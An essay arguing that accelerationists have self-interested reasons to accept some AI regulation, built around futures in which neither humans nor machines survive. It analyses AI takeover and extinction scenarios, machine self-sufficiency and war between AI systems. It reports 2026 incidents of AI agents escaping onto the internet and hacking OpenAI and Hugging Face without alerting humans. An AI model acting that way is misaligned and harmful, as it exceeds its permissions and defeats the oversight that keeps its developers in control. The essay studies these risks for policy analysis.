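# The accelerationist case for regulating AI, and futures in which neither humans nor machines survive

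## What accelerationists want, and what would count as losing

Accelerationism is the view that technological progress should be faster and less restrained. Its adherents now apply it mainly to artificial intelligence (AI), and most of them oppose laws that would limit how companies build AI systems. They agree much less about why speed matters. Some want cures and cheap goods for people. Others want their own country to stay ahead of its rivals, or care about the growth of intelligence in any form, and a few would be content for machines to replace humanity. Anyone who hopes to persuade all of them that some regulation is in their interest has to start from an outcome they would all consider a loss, such as a future in which neither people nor machines survive.

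### From Nick Land to the manifesto

The idea is older than the present AI industry. In 1972 the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push further into it, and they suggested pushing further. In the 1990s Nick Land, a philosopher then at the University of Warwick, gave that passage an anti-Marxist reading. His 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* explains his version with two kinds of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, correcting each drift to hold a room near one temperature. Land argues that capitalism works by positive feedback. Commerce and industry stimulate each other, and the process keeps speeding up with nothing outside it to hold it steady. On his account, this process has no purpose except its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master."

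The critic Benjamin Noys, an opponent of accelerationism, gave it its name in 2010. Three years later Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to build a left-wing version that would use capitalism's technology to get beyond capitalism. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, considers that movement largely spent. He finds the word still used by violent far-right extremists, who mean hastening social conflict (a usage with no bearing on AI policy), and by company leaders, who mean effective accelerationism.

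*Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, traces the launch of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, to a May 2022 tweet by Beff Jezos. This is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many of whose members worry about AI. Two months after the tweet, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out the physics that they believe supports e/acc.

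Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, then gave these ideas a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). It defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and lists both Jezos and Land among its "patron saints". Andreessen also borrows Land's phrase "the techno-capital machine" for the way markets and technology feed each other, but in his version the machine serves people, whereas in Land's it makes use of them for a while. Some older accelerationists found the new movement rather funny, and Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses it as accelerationism for centrists.

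The movement's influence is hard to measure. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) assert that accelerationism is shaping AI development, but they do not test the claim. They worry more about the movement's faith in markets than about its faith in technology. Political funding is better evidence of influence. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide from September 2026, reports that Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman founded a political fund, Leading the Future, which supports pro-AI candidates and campaigns against those who favour regulation.

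### What each kind of accelerationist values

Andreessen's main concern is human prosperity. He wants physical goods to become as cheap as pencils and AI to find cures for common causes of death, and he thinks the human population could reach 50 billion and then spread to other planets. The investor Garry Tan similarly told a critic of e/acc, in a tweet that Xenogothic reproduces, that the movement's supporters care about creating human abundance. Andreessen writes, "All the machines work for us." If people died out and the machines flourished, the machines would have nobody to work for, and this kind of accelerationist would have failed. Andreessen also holds that slowing AI causes deaths, so he would count delay as a failure too, though a smaller one than extinction.

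A second motive is national advantage. A Texas Public Radio guide distinguishes e/acc from the "tech right", whose members also want speed but chiefly want the United States to dominate. They fear that regulation would let China overtake it. The guide's leading example is David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Andreessen belongs to this group as well as the first. He writes, "A technologically strong America is a force for good in a dangerous world." Someone who cared only about national advantage would count a Chinese lead as failure even if Chinese AI cured every disease on Andreessen's list. But most people in this camp presumably want the United States to lead because of what they think its lead protects.

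Jezos and bayeslord start instead from physics. Their argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is roughly that matter through which energy flows tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy. Life is matter that has become good at this, and it copies itself because more copies capture more. Intelligence does the same on a shorter timescale by spotting patterns that lead to resources, and capitalism does it for a whole civilisation by moving resources to the firms and institutions that use them well. They conclude that people should help this process along rather than slow it, and they would count a civilisation that stops growing as a failure. The argument doesn't require the intelligence to be human, and they write that "e/acc has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life".

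The "therefore" is the weak step, because a physical tendency does not give anyone a duty to assist it. A reader commenting beneath the notes illustrates this with a doctor who declines to treat a cancer because the universe wills that the patient's nutrients return to the soil. But the argument for regulation requires only that some accelerationists hold this value, not that it is well founded.

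Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI systems to replace humanity. Its best-known scientific voice is Richard Sutton, whom the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel introduces as one of the founding fathers of reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by trial and reward). In *The future of AI*, an abstract for a talk, Sutton suggests that one can see AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and should then embrace it. In another talk, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he spoke of AI systems as possible "successors" whose rise people should not resist. These statements do not go as far as welcoming human extinction. Successionists at an invitation-only meeting went further. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, by a journalist they had invited, reports that they think AI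 may become morally superior to people, that it would then be wrong to restrain it or even to fit it to human values, and that humanity should hand over the world even if that means dying out. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though attendance is weak evidence that they share these views.

According to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the view appeals to people because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and a story in which replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves that pain. This may well be true of some successionists, but it does not show that they are wrong. They would count as failure a future with no machine heirs, either because people refused to build them or because the heirs did not last. Many would also require the heirs to be worthy of replacing us. *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, Faggella's interview with Sutton,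 is part of a series on how to define a "worthy successor", an AI valuable enough that humanity could rightly hand the future to it.

These categories describe values rather than groups of people. Andreessen holds two of these values, and the e/acc label covers both Tan, who talks about human abundance, and Verdon, who considers himself a post-humanist. Successionism doesn't strictly require haste either, since someone who wants excellent machine heirs might be willing to wait for them. The differences show only when the aims conflict, so it helps to list the possible outcomes.

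### Four outcomes

Humanity may or may not survive the development of AI, and the same is true of the machines. Survival here means that a population lasts, so a data centre that runs for a few weeks after the last engineer has died would not count as machine survival.

| | Machines survive | Machines do not survive |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive | Both survive | Only humans survive |
| Humans do not survive | Only machines survive | Mutual loss |

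Mutual loss is thus an outcome in which neither humanity nor any lasting population of AI systems survives. The next table shows how each kind of accelerationist should judge each outcome. These judgments are inferences from the values described above; Andreessen, for example, never ranks these futures.

| What the accelerationist values | Both survive | Only humans survive | Only machines survive | Mutual loss |
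|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human prosperity | Accepts | A setback, open to repair | Rejects | Rejects |
| National advantage | Accepts if own country leads | Accepts if no rival gains | Rejects | Rejects |
| Growth of intelligence or energy use | Accepts | Rejects as stagnation | Accepts | Rejects |
| Succession by machines | Accepts if people do not hold the machines down | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

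Accelerationists disagree most deeply about the future in which only machines survive. Andreessen would see it as a catastrophe, while a successionist might see it as the goal. A warning that AI could kill everyone therefore need not alarm a successionist. Mutual loss, in which neither humans nor machines survive, would defeat the aims of both, because there would be no people to prosper, no country to lead, no growing intelligence and no heirs. Jezos and bayeslord explicitly want to preserve "the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence itself", and mutual loss would end it, at least on Earth.

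Most accelerationists would also consider a world with humans and no advanced AI a bad outcome, but people in that world could change their minds and try again. If neither humans nor machines survived, nobody would be left to try. The argument for regulation depends largely on this difference.

The tables record only who survives, not whether surviving machines would be conscious or do anything a successionist could admire. If the machines carried on nothing of value, their survival might still amount to a loss.

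### Rules, limits and bans

The AI systems of late 2026 are capable enough to make these outcomes a practical political concern. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test across ten areas of human cognition on which GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Results were strong in mathematics and writing but poor in long-term memory, and newer models have since overtaken both. AI systems have also become more autonomous. Texas Public Radio reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got onto the internet against their developers' intentions and did things nobody had approved. Swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack OpenAI itself and Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI software, without alerting any human. All these systems still depend on people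 to power and repair their hardware.

The incidents and the public resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September set off a loud argument about what to do. The participants often misunderstood each other because they used "regulation" to mean different things.

Regulation here means rules that a government makes and can enforce. A typical rule lets developers carry on if they meet certain conditions, such as testing a system before release or reporting accidents. Self-regulation means limits that developers set and enforce themselves, alone or jointly, without being legally required to. A developer can usually drop such a limit when it becomes inconvenient. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems of the day), especially of AI that builds AI, without stopping it. Governments could impose pacing by law, or companies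 could agree on it among themselves.

A ban forbids an activity whatever precautions the developer takes, while a pause forbids it for a time or until some condition holds. Most regulatory systems forbid a few things outright and permit the rest, so the line between regulation and prohibition is not perfectly sharp, but the difference in ambition is large. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause on AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people in every domain. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist who shared a platform with him, asked for a slower pace and a national regulator. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called for a slowdown, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, argued against one and favored light regulation. An accelerationist could reject everything Sanders proposed and still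 have to decide whether to support a slowdown, a national regulator or light regulation.

### The argument for regulation

The case that accelerationists should accept some regulation has four premises:

1. Accelerationists value some future that they expect progress to bring.
2. Some outcomes destroy that future for humans and machines alike.
3. Unregulated competition makes those outcomes likelier than they need be.
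4. Some rules would reduce the danger at a cost in speed worth paying.

If all four hold, accelerationists have reason to support those rules on their own terms, without becoming more cautious or caring more about humans. The conclusion concerns only *some* rules, so a badly drafted law does not refute it, and the argument's success would not show that any particular bill is good.

An example with invented numbers makes "worth paying" in premise 4 a little more exact. Suppose the chance of mutual loss is 10% and a rule would cut it to 9%, raising the chance of avoiding that loss from 90% to 91%. If mutual loss is worth nothing and the other outcomes keep their relative odds, the rule is worthwhile as long as the delay and expense use up less than about 1.1% (one part in 91) of the value of the future it protects. Someone who thinks the danger is one in a million will accept almost no delay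 or expense, and someone who thinks a year's delay loses a great deal of value will accept few rules even at 10%. Much of the disagreement between accelerationists and their critics is about these quantities.

The argument is stronger for some accelerationists than for others. Those who value human prosperity or national advantage lose if only machines survive, and also in mutual loss, so they have more to fear from an uncontrolled race. Successionists, and those who value intelligence as such, lose nothing essential if capable and valuable machines outlive humanity. For them the argument depends on the chance of mutual loss and the chance that the surviving machines would be worthless. If both turned out to be very unlikely, the argument would still be strong for Andreessen but much weaker for a successionist.

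Each premise also has an accelerationist who would dispute it. Land describes a process with no goal beyond itself, so premise 1 does not obviously apply to him, and he thinks the time for collective decisions has nearly run out. Andreessen says he believes in neither utopia nor apocalypse, which amounts to doubting premise 2. Sutton challenges premise 4 when he warns in his abstract against centralised control founded on fear. Jezos and bayeslord would dispute premise 3 because they expect free competition to discover what works, and they think regulators would get in its way because their models of society are too crude. Competition often does work like that, but only if some competitors survive the failures and carry on. Whether an AI race could leave no survivors depends on the mechanisms involved.

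## How humans and machines could both be destroyed

Machines that outlived humans would need electricity, spare parts and new chips, all of which people now provide. As long as AI depends on human labour, anything that killed every human would also destroy the AI systems, probably within a few years. It is harder to say how long this dependence will last, whether anything is likely to kill every human in the meantime, and whether machines that no longer needed people could still destroy themselves.

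### What the machines depend on

*A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, argues that an AI might depend on humans for its own survival. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who compared losing a conflict with a very capable AI to everybody on Earth falling dead within the same second. If that happened, nobody would be left to run the data centres.

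Electricity would probably fail first, because data centres depend on a grid whose power stations are run by people. Some stations might run unattended for a while, but fuel would stop arriving and nobody would clear the faults. Other parts would break too, and their replacements come from factories that need both workers and power. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing, at about five to seven years. Replacing one takes a supply chain that is spread around the world, with a few firms controlling each step. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy even with those engineers alive.

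In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss the same dependence. They consider a smaller disaster in which everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. An AI in a data centre would be worse off because it has no hands. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, though she says she doesn't know the number and would like someone to work it out.

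### How long the hardware would last

We can estimate the timescale with a simple model in which nobody makes new processors and existing ones last six years on average, the middle of the AI Impacts range. If a processor's chance of failing doesn't depend on its age, the share still running after $t$ years is $e^{-t/6}$.

| Years since production stopped | Share of processors still running |
|---|---|
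| 1 | 85% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 4% |

An AI population would survive only if it became self-sufficient before this decline disabled it, meaning that it could power, repair and replace its own hardware without human labour. The model is an illustration, not a forecast. Real hardware wears out with age, so fewer chips would fail in the early years, and more would fail later, than the table shows. The table also assumes that the power stays on throughout.

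The model is still useful for working out what would help an AI population last longer. Starting with twice as many processors delays the date at which a given number remain by only about four years (six times the natural logarithm of 2). Needing fewer processors helps much more, since an AI population that could run on a thousandth of the original stock would last about 41 years.

It could make the chips last even longer by switching most of them off and keeping them as spares. If only one chip in a hundred had to run at any time, and the others did not age on the shelf, the stock would last about 600 years. Chips do age on the shelf, as do cooling pumps and power supplies, so the real figure would be lower. Still, the estimate suggests that the machines would be more likely to stop because the power failed and nobody was there to fix it than because they ran out of processors.

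### Waiting, stockpiling and rebuilding

The obvious reply to the dependence argument is that a capable AI with long-term goals would understand it, and would wait until robots could replace human labour before getting rid of humans, if its goals required that. AI Impacts accepts that this is possible but thinks the preparation would be hard to hide. An AI could not be confident that it could run a chip factory until it had run one, and people are much more likely to notice an AI making semiconductors than to notice it lying about its goals. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that a conventional robot economy would be visible and that people could attack it before it was finished.

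The trouble with this answer is that nobody may need to hide anything. Companies want robots that can run factories and power stations, and they will pay for them openly. In a January 2026 post, Cotra expects AI firms and chip makers to race to automate their own operations as soon as AI can do the work. An AI that wanted independence could then work towards it by helping with a popular commercial project.

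An AI could also keep people on as workers. AI Impacts doubts that it could coerce or persuade all the specialists it needed, because there are many of them, spread across many countries. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for physical tasks. Humanity would then survive, at least for a time, though Andreessen would be unlikely to call its condition prosperity.

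A reader commenting on the AI Impacts essay complains more broadly that it never considers the AI's perspective and so misses obvious partial solutions, such as solar panels. A single AI, as able as a first-rate engineer, running on one chip wired to a solar panel and steering two robots, would need no grid. The robots could scavenge more chips and panels, each running another copy of the AI, and build more robots from scrap. An abandoned civilisation would contain many spare parts, and under the hardware model the AI would have decades to collect them.

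This is a good reply, and it reduces what an AI would need to survive from a complete industrial economy to a few capable robots. But it also assumes that the AI would have engineering skill in the physical world and robots dexterous enough to build other robots from salvage, and both are in dispute. Without such robots, stockpiles would only delay the AI's failure.

If the replies succeed, machines survive but humans still do not, so people are no safer.

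### When AI could be self-sufficient

Cotra counts AI systems as self-sufficient only if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to mine, build power stations and invent substitutes when materials ran short. In January 2026 she thought that this might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it happening within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

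Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra notes that manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots, and she thinks they are limited mainly by poor control software, which AI progress should improve. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week can't replace a worker. He expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable copies. He has seen delivery robots and self-driving cars work well in demonstrations and then spread slowly.

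*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) is closer to Cotra's view of hardware. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a simple two-fingered hook, so robots may need better control more than better fingers. Binder then uses US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate that an economy could double roughly every year if machines did all the work and it reinvested its output. *The industrial explosion* gives about the same doubling time for fully autonomous robot factories.

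These figures start from the arrival of AI that can do human cognitive work, and Binder says nobody knows whether that will happen in 2030 or 2050. The build-out would then take years, because few autonomous robots exist today. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time. *The industrial explosion* also predicts an earlier stage in which AI directs human labourers. Output could rise tenfold during that stage, while the machines still depended on people.

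A robot industry could become enormous and look independent while still relying on a small number of people. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. That is a fair point about growth, but the same economy would stop if the people doing that task died. Lee expects a similar division of work, with machines doing 95% to 99% of a job and a person doing the rest.

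So the period of dependence could end around 2031 or last past the end of the century. These are two people's judgments, and they can't be averaged into a measurement. At least both know what would change their minds. Lee says that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, and Cotra would expect to be wrong about the robot route if robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. (She also allows for another route, in which very capable AI designs tiny self-replicating machines, and its timing is harder to bound.)

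### How hard it would be to kill everyone

If machines depend on humans, human extinction would destroy both. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a team that studied whether AI could cause that extinction. He describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it using scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change. The researchers asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

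Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, because people are too numerous and too spread out. They considered engineered disease a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that cut themselves off. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could revive the species. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, but secret industrial production of far more potent greenhouse gases could in principle make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

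According to Vermeer, an AI could carry out any of these scenarios only if it had extinction as an objective, controlled the relevant physical systems, got people to help while hiding its purpose for long enough, and could keep operating without human support once society began to collapse. The team thought none of the scenarios could happen by accident. But Vermeer says someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

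A few thousand people could revive the species, while Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions to keep today's AI running. If both figures are even roughly right, AI is currently much more fragile than humanity. A catastrophe that left a million survivors would end the AI population but not the human one. Most disasters in the next few years, even terrible ones, would therefore fall into the "only humans survive" box.

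Vermeer's last requirement, that an AI be able to operate without people in order to finish killing them, makes it even less likely that both would be destroyed, but doesn't rule it out. An AI might be able to finish the killing with a few years of stored power and working robots, even if it couldn't make the new chips and power equipment it would need to last. On the simple hardware model, 43% of its processors would still be running after five years. Some harms would also continue after the machines had stopped, because the gases that Vermeer describes persist for hundreds or thousands of years.

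Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that once people have lost control, an AI could take billions of years to carry out its plan. That much time would remove many of the obstacles that the RAND team found. But an AI could last that long only if it could maintain itself or kept people alive to maintain it, so the objection is a better reason to expect machines to outlive us than to expect both to perish. A more serious limit of the RAND work is that the team examined only three familiar threats, so its conclusions can't be extended to technologies that a far more capable AI might invent.

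### Bad judgment and human attackers

An AI that valued its own future and understood its situation would not kill the people it depended on. While machines still depend on people, both could be destroyed only if an AI did not value its future or misunderstood its situation.

The AI might overestimate its ability to run its supply chain without people. It could read every manual in the semiconductor industry and still lack knowledge that nobody wrote down. AI Impacts describes killing everyone before testing the whole supply chain as a gamble on untested skills. This misjudgment would be easiest to make during the ambiguous period Cotra expects, when robots are everywhere, people do odd tasks here and there, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are.

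The AI might also not care whether it lasts. AI Impacts points out that the argument for restraint assumes long-term goals. A system trying to complete a task by Friday would have no reason to worry about the chip supply in ten years. AI Impacts adds that such a system would also have less reason to seize power or kill anyone, since an AI would mostly do those things to secure a distant future. I think this is correct about the AI's own motives, but people can supply other motives.

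People could use AI to start the catastrophe themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* lists several ways AI could cause or worsen a war. It could speed up weapons development and make the future look all-or-nothing, which raises the stakes between great powers. It could lead to weapons more destructive than nuclear ones. Automated systems could also miscalculate or undermine nuclear deterrence, escalating a conflict that nobody intended. None of this requires an AI with its own plans, or people who want the machines to survive. Based on the RAND team's findings, a nuclear war would probably still leave survivors, so this route would destroy both humans and machines only if the new weapons were much worse than nuclear ones or if someone set out to kill everybody.

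Present AI systems seem unable to cause such destruction on their own initiative. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged them incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. That judgment concerns current abilities and may not hold for the systems of 2030, and Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

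### War between AI systems

Machines that no longer needed people might still threaten one another. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure*, an AI that gained control of one country would need time to build up its industry, and other AI systems could use that time to take over other countries. Binder's growth figures suggest that these rivals could become heavily armed, since military power rests on industrial capacity. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, so a side that was falling behind might feel pressure to strike early.

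Such a war would end in mutual loss only if it left no side able to rebuild. If the machines have spread widely, it seems unlikely that a war would destroy every factory, robot and store of parts. It is easier to imagine the two sides depending on each other's factories. Essential steps in making chips now take place in different countries, and a few firms control each step. If rival AI populations inherited that arrangement, each could rely on factories in the other's territory, and a war that wrecked a few of them would leave both sides with hardware they could not replace. The decline in the simple model would then apply to the victor as well as the loser. People would be caught in the fighting, and might have lost control of the farms and power stations they needed to live.

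This is speculation about populations of machines that do not yet exist. The scenario becomes less plausible as the machines spread out, since one surviving group with a full set of industrial skills would be enough to prevent the destruction of both humans and machines. A conflict would be most dangerous soon after the machines become self-sufficient, when there might be only one chip industry to fight over.

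### An AI that stops working towards its goals

Machines could also outlive humanity and then fail on their own. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that any superintelligence people design will eventually tamper with its own utility function, the rule that scores how good each situation is for the AI, and become inert.

Menezes illustrates this with a sliding puzzle of numbered tiles on a three-by-three grid. The AI scores 100 points for putting the tiles in order and loses one point for every step. In his example, the best ordinary solution takes two steps and scores 98. If the AI can rewrite the scoring rule so that every arrangement is worth infinity, no solution can beat that, so it makes the change and leaves the tiles alone. He thinks safeguards would only delay this, because a superintelligence could by definition defeat any protection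 a human could devise.

The argument depends on which rule the AI uses to judge the change. Under the original rule, rewriting the rule scores −1 because the tiles are still out of order, while solving the puzzle scores 98. An AI that judges its options by its present goals would therefore leave the rule alone. Only an AI whose goal is a high score, whatever the score measures, would tamper with it. Training by reward might produce that kind of AI, but Menezes has not shown that all designed superintelligences would be like that. Even one that was might stay active, because if its goal was to get high scores for as long as possible, it would have reason to protect the machinery that produced them.

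Humanity would be destroyed as well only if the AI killed everyone, or made everyone fatally dependent on it, before going inert. If it went inert earlier, it would be a broken product, and its owners would switch it off or train another. Menezes also allows that machines could survive. He thinks AI systems that arise through evolution would keep a drive to persist, and that a designed AI might start such an evolutionary process before it learned to alter its own goals. A large population of slightly varied AI copies might also evolve this way without anyone planning it, since copies that stopped maintaining themselves would disappear and the others would carry on.

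### What a silent sky can tell us

The galaxy has many stars and planets, yet nobody has detected another civilisation, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. One possible answer is a "great filter", a barrier that almost no civilisation gets past. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI is this barrier. He argues that AI develops much faster than space travel, so civilisations face its dangers before they have a refuge beyond their home planet.

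Garrett describes two ways AI could lead to disaster. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups could build it into weapons and military decision-making, where its speed might turn a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both the biological civilisation and its AI. Later, a superintelligence might find its makers a nuisance and eliminate them. Garrett finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would need its makers, but this conclusion is hasty because intelligence alone does not supply power stations or chip factories.

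He then estimates how many civilisations we should expect to find, using the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by a series of fractions and by $L$, the number of years for which a civilisation sends out radio signals. He takes the astronomical terms together as about 0.1 and adopts an optimistic 0.1 for the chance that life, intelligence and technology all arise. This gives

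$$N \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01\,L$$

where $N$ is the number of civilisations in the galaxy that are sending signals at any one time. If AI ends them after 100 to 200 years, $N$ is 1 or 2, and it is no surprise that searches have found nobody.

The calculation shows that Garrett's hypothesis is consistent with the silence, which is weak support for it. He takes the lifetime of 100 to 200 years from his scenario, not from observation. A commenter on Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) accuses him of assuming his conclusion and fitting the reasoning to it. The result also depends heavily on the optimistic value of 0.1, and Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the true value were one in a million, $N$ would be only 0.1 even if civilisations lasted a million years each, and AI would not be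 needed to explain the silence.

A further problem for Garrett is that if superintelligent AI kills its makers and lives on, we should see the machines instead. The Centauri Dreams post raises this objection, and Garrett agrees that machines would be especially good at spreading through the galaxy. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* finds it unlikely that an AI aggressive enough to kill its creators would have no urge to expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that it is hard to explain why a civilisation with AI and autonomous industry would not send out at least some quiet probes. This supports the objection but also weakens it, because we might not notice quiet probes.

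We see no machines from other civilisations, but this is only weak evidence that humans and machines would both be destroyed, because it has several possible explanations. If machines that outlived their makers would be visible, their absence may mean that machines usually die too, but only if civilisations that build AI are common, and nobody knows whether they are. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) suggests instead that civilisations die out through falling populations while their machines remain unconscious tools. Humans and machines would then both be lost slowly, without AI killing anyone, although it is unclear why a machine would have to be conscious in order to spread.

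### Before and after self-sufficiency

The dependence argument is well supported for the present. If every human died this year, no known AI system could keep its hardware running for long. It is more doubtful that humans would go extinct. While machines still depend on people, the best-supported way both could be destroyed is a deliberate catastrophe whose harm keeps spreading after the machines fail. It could be started by people using AI, or by an AI that was indifferent to its own survival or overestimated its independence. The RAND team's work suggests that causing extinction this way would be very difficult but not impossible. Cotra estimates that the period of dependence will more likely than not end by early 2036, while Lee estimates that it will probably last into the second half of the century.

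Once machines can sustain themselves, it would take a second disaster to destroy them along with humanity. War between AI systems is a more credible cause than Menezes's inert superintelligence, which requires a particular kind of AI and unlucky timing. Such a war is most likely to destroy them all in the early years, when they might still share a few vital factories. A successionist therefore has most to fear from mutual loss before machines become self-sufficient, when killing humanity would also destroy its intended successors. After that, the machines would probably survive human extinction, though they might not be successors worth having.

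## When surviving machines would not count as successors

A population of machines could last for a billion years without doing anything a successionist cares about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a technologically advanced society in which factories run and inventions keep improving, but nobody benefits because no one feels anything. Successionists can accept a future in which only machines survive, but most would probably reject this one.

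This isn't mutual loss, because the machines still exist. But the loss may be as great for anyone who cares what the machines are like, and in one respect it could be greater. If humans and machines both died out but some animals survived, another intelligent species might evolve over the next few hundred million years. Machines that had taken over the planet's land and sunlight would probably prevent that.

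### Two stories and three cases

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the essayist Scott Alexander starts from a quarrel between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page, who called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Alexander at first thought no argument could bridge this difference in values, but then found he could imagine stories that would put him on either side.

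In Alexander's optimistic story, AI systems and cyborgs settle the galaxy while ordinary humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. The settlers have hopes, political squabbles and monuments to the great robots of the past. Their art would mean no more to us than *Ulysses* to a caveman, but it is still art. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious AI kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, including whatever records we left. He thinks the default future lies between the two, and that he could find it catastrophic or basically fine depending on the details.

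Three cases help to show which details matter:

- **A paperclip maximiser** is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclips stand for any goal that nobody would value. Assume, as Alexander does, that it isn't conscious.
- **An unconscious economy** has many machines and no overall goal. Chip makers supply data centres, whose AI systems design better chip factories, and everything grows. None of the machines is conscious.
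- **A billion copies of one contented mind** are conscious and happy. They are also all the same, and they want nothing to change.

### Five tests of a successor

Alexander asks whether the machines would be conscious, whether they would be distinct individuals, and whether they would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. A successionist might reasonably add care for others and continued growth. The table gives one reading of how well each case meets these criteria.

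| Test | Paperclip maximiser | Unconscious economy | A billion contented copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Variety of individuals | Fails | Many machines, but nobody inside them | Fails |
| Care for others | Fails | Cooperates when it pays | Unclear |
| Curiosity | Only about what helps make paperclips | Only about what pays | Probably fails |
| Continued growth | Passes | Passes | Probably fails |

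Alexander admits that consciousness is a fuzzy idea, but he thinks that erasing it from the universe forever might be a total loss. If we are lucky, consciousness comes with information processing, and anything able enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are. But it may be that only a few kinds of useful processing produce it. He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that current AI has nothing like them. This is weak evidence against AI consciousness, since nobody knows whether consciousness needs the waves or merely occurs alongside them.

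Asking the machines whether they have feelings wouldn't settle the matter either. A language model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any, and its developer can train it to claim or deny them. So nobody yet knows how to carry out the test that matters most to many people.

Alexander is also more willing to accept successors that are clearly separate individuals. Modern AI looks promising because millions of instances of a model can run at once, but he points out that many instances working together might resemble a hive mind more than a nation. The swarms of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 don't settle which they resemble, because both a nation and a hive mind can coordinate an attack. It is also disputable whether a billion contented copies are worth more than one if they all have exactly the same experience. The case looks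 less bleak if their experiences start to differ, because they then become different individuals.

People easily confuse two properties involved in caring for others: being able to suffer, which gives others a reason to treat a being well, and wanting things that are good. An AI could suffer terribly and still want only paperclips, or run an excellent hospital without feeling anything. A successor worth handing the future to would need good aims as well as feelings, because it would decide what happened to everyone else. The economy only imitates care, since its firms support one another only while it is profitable. The contented copies might look after each other, but a mind that stayed content whatever happened to its neighbours would not be a worthy successor.

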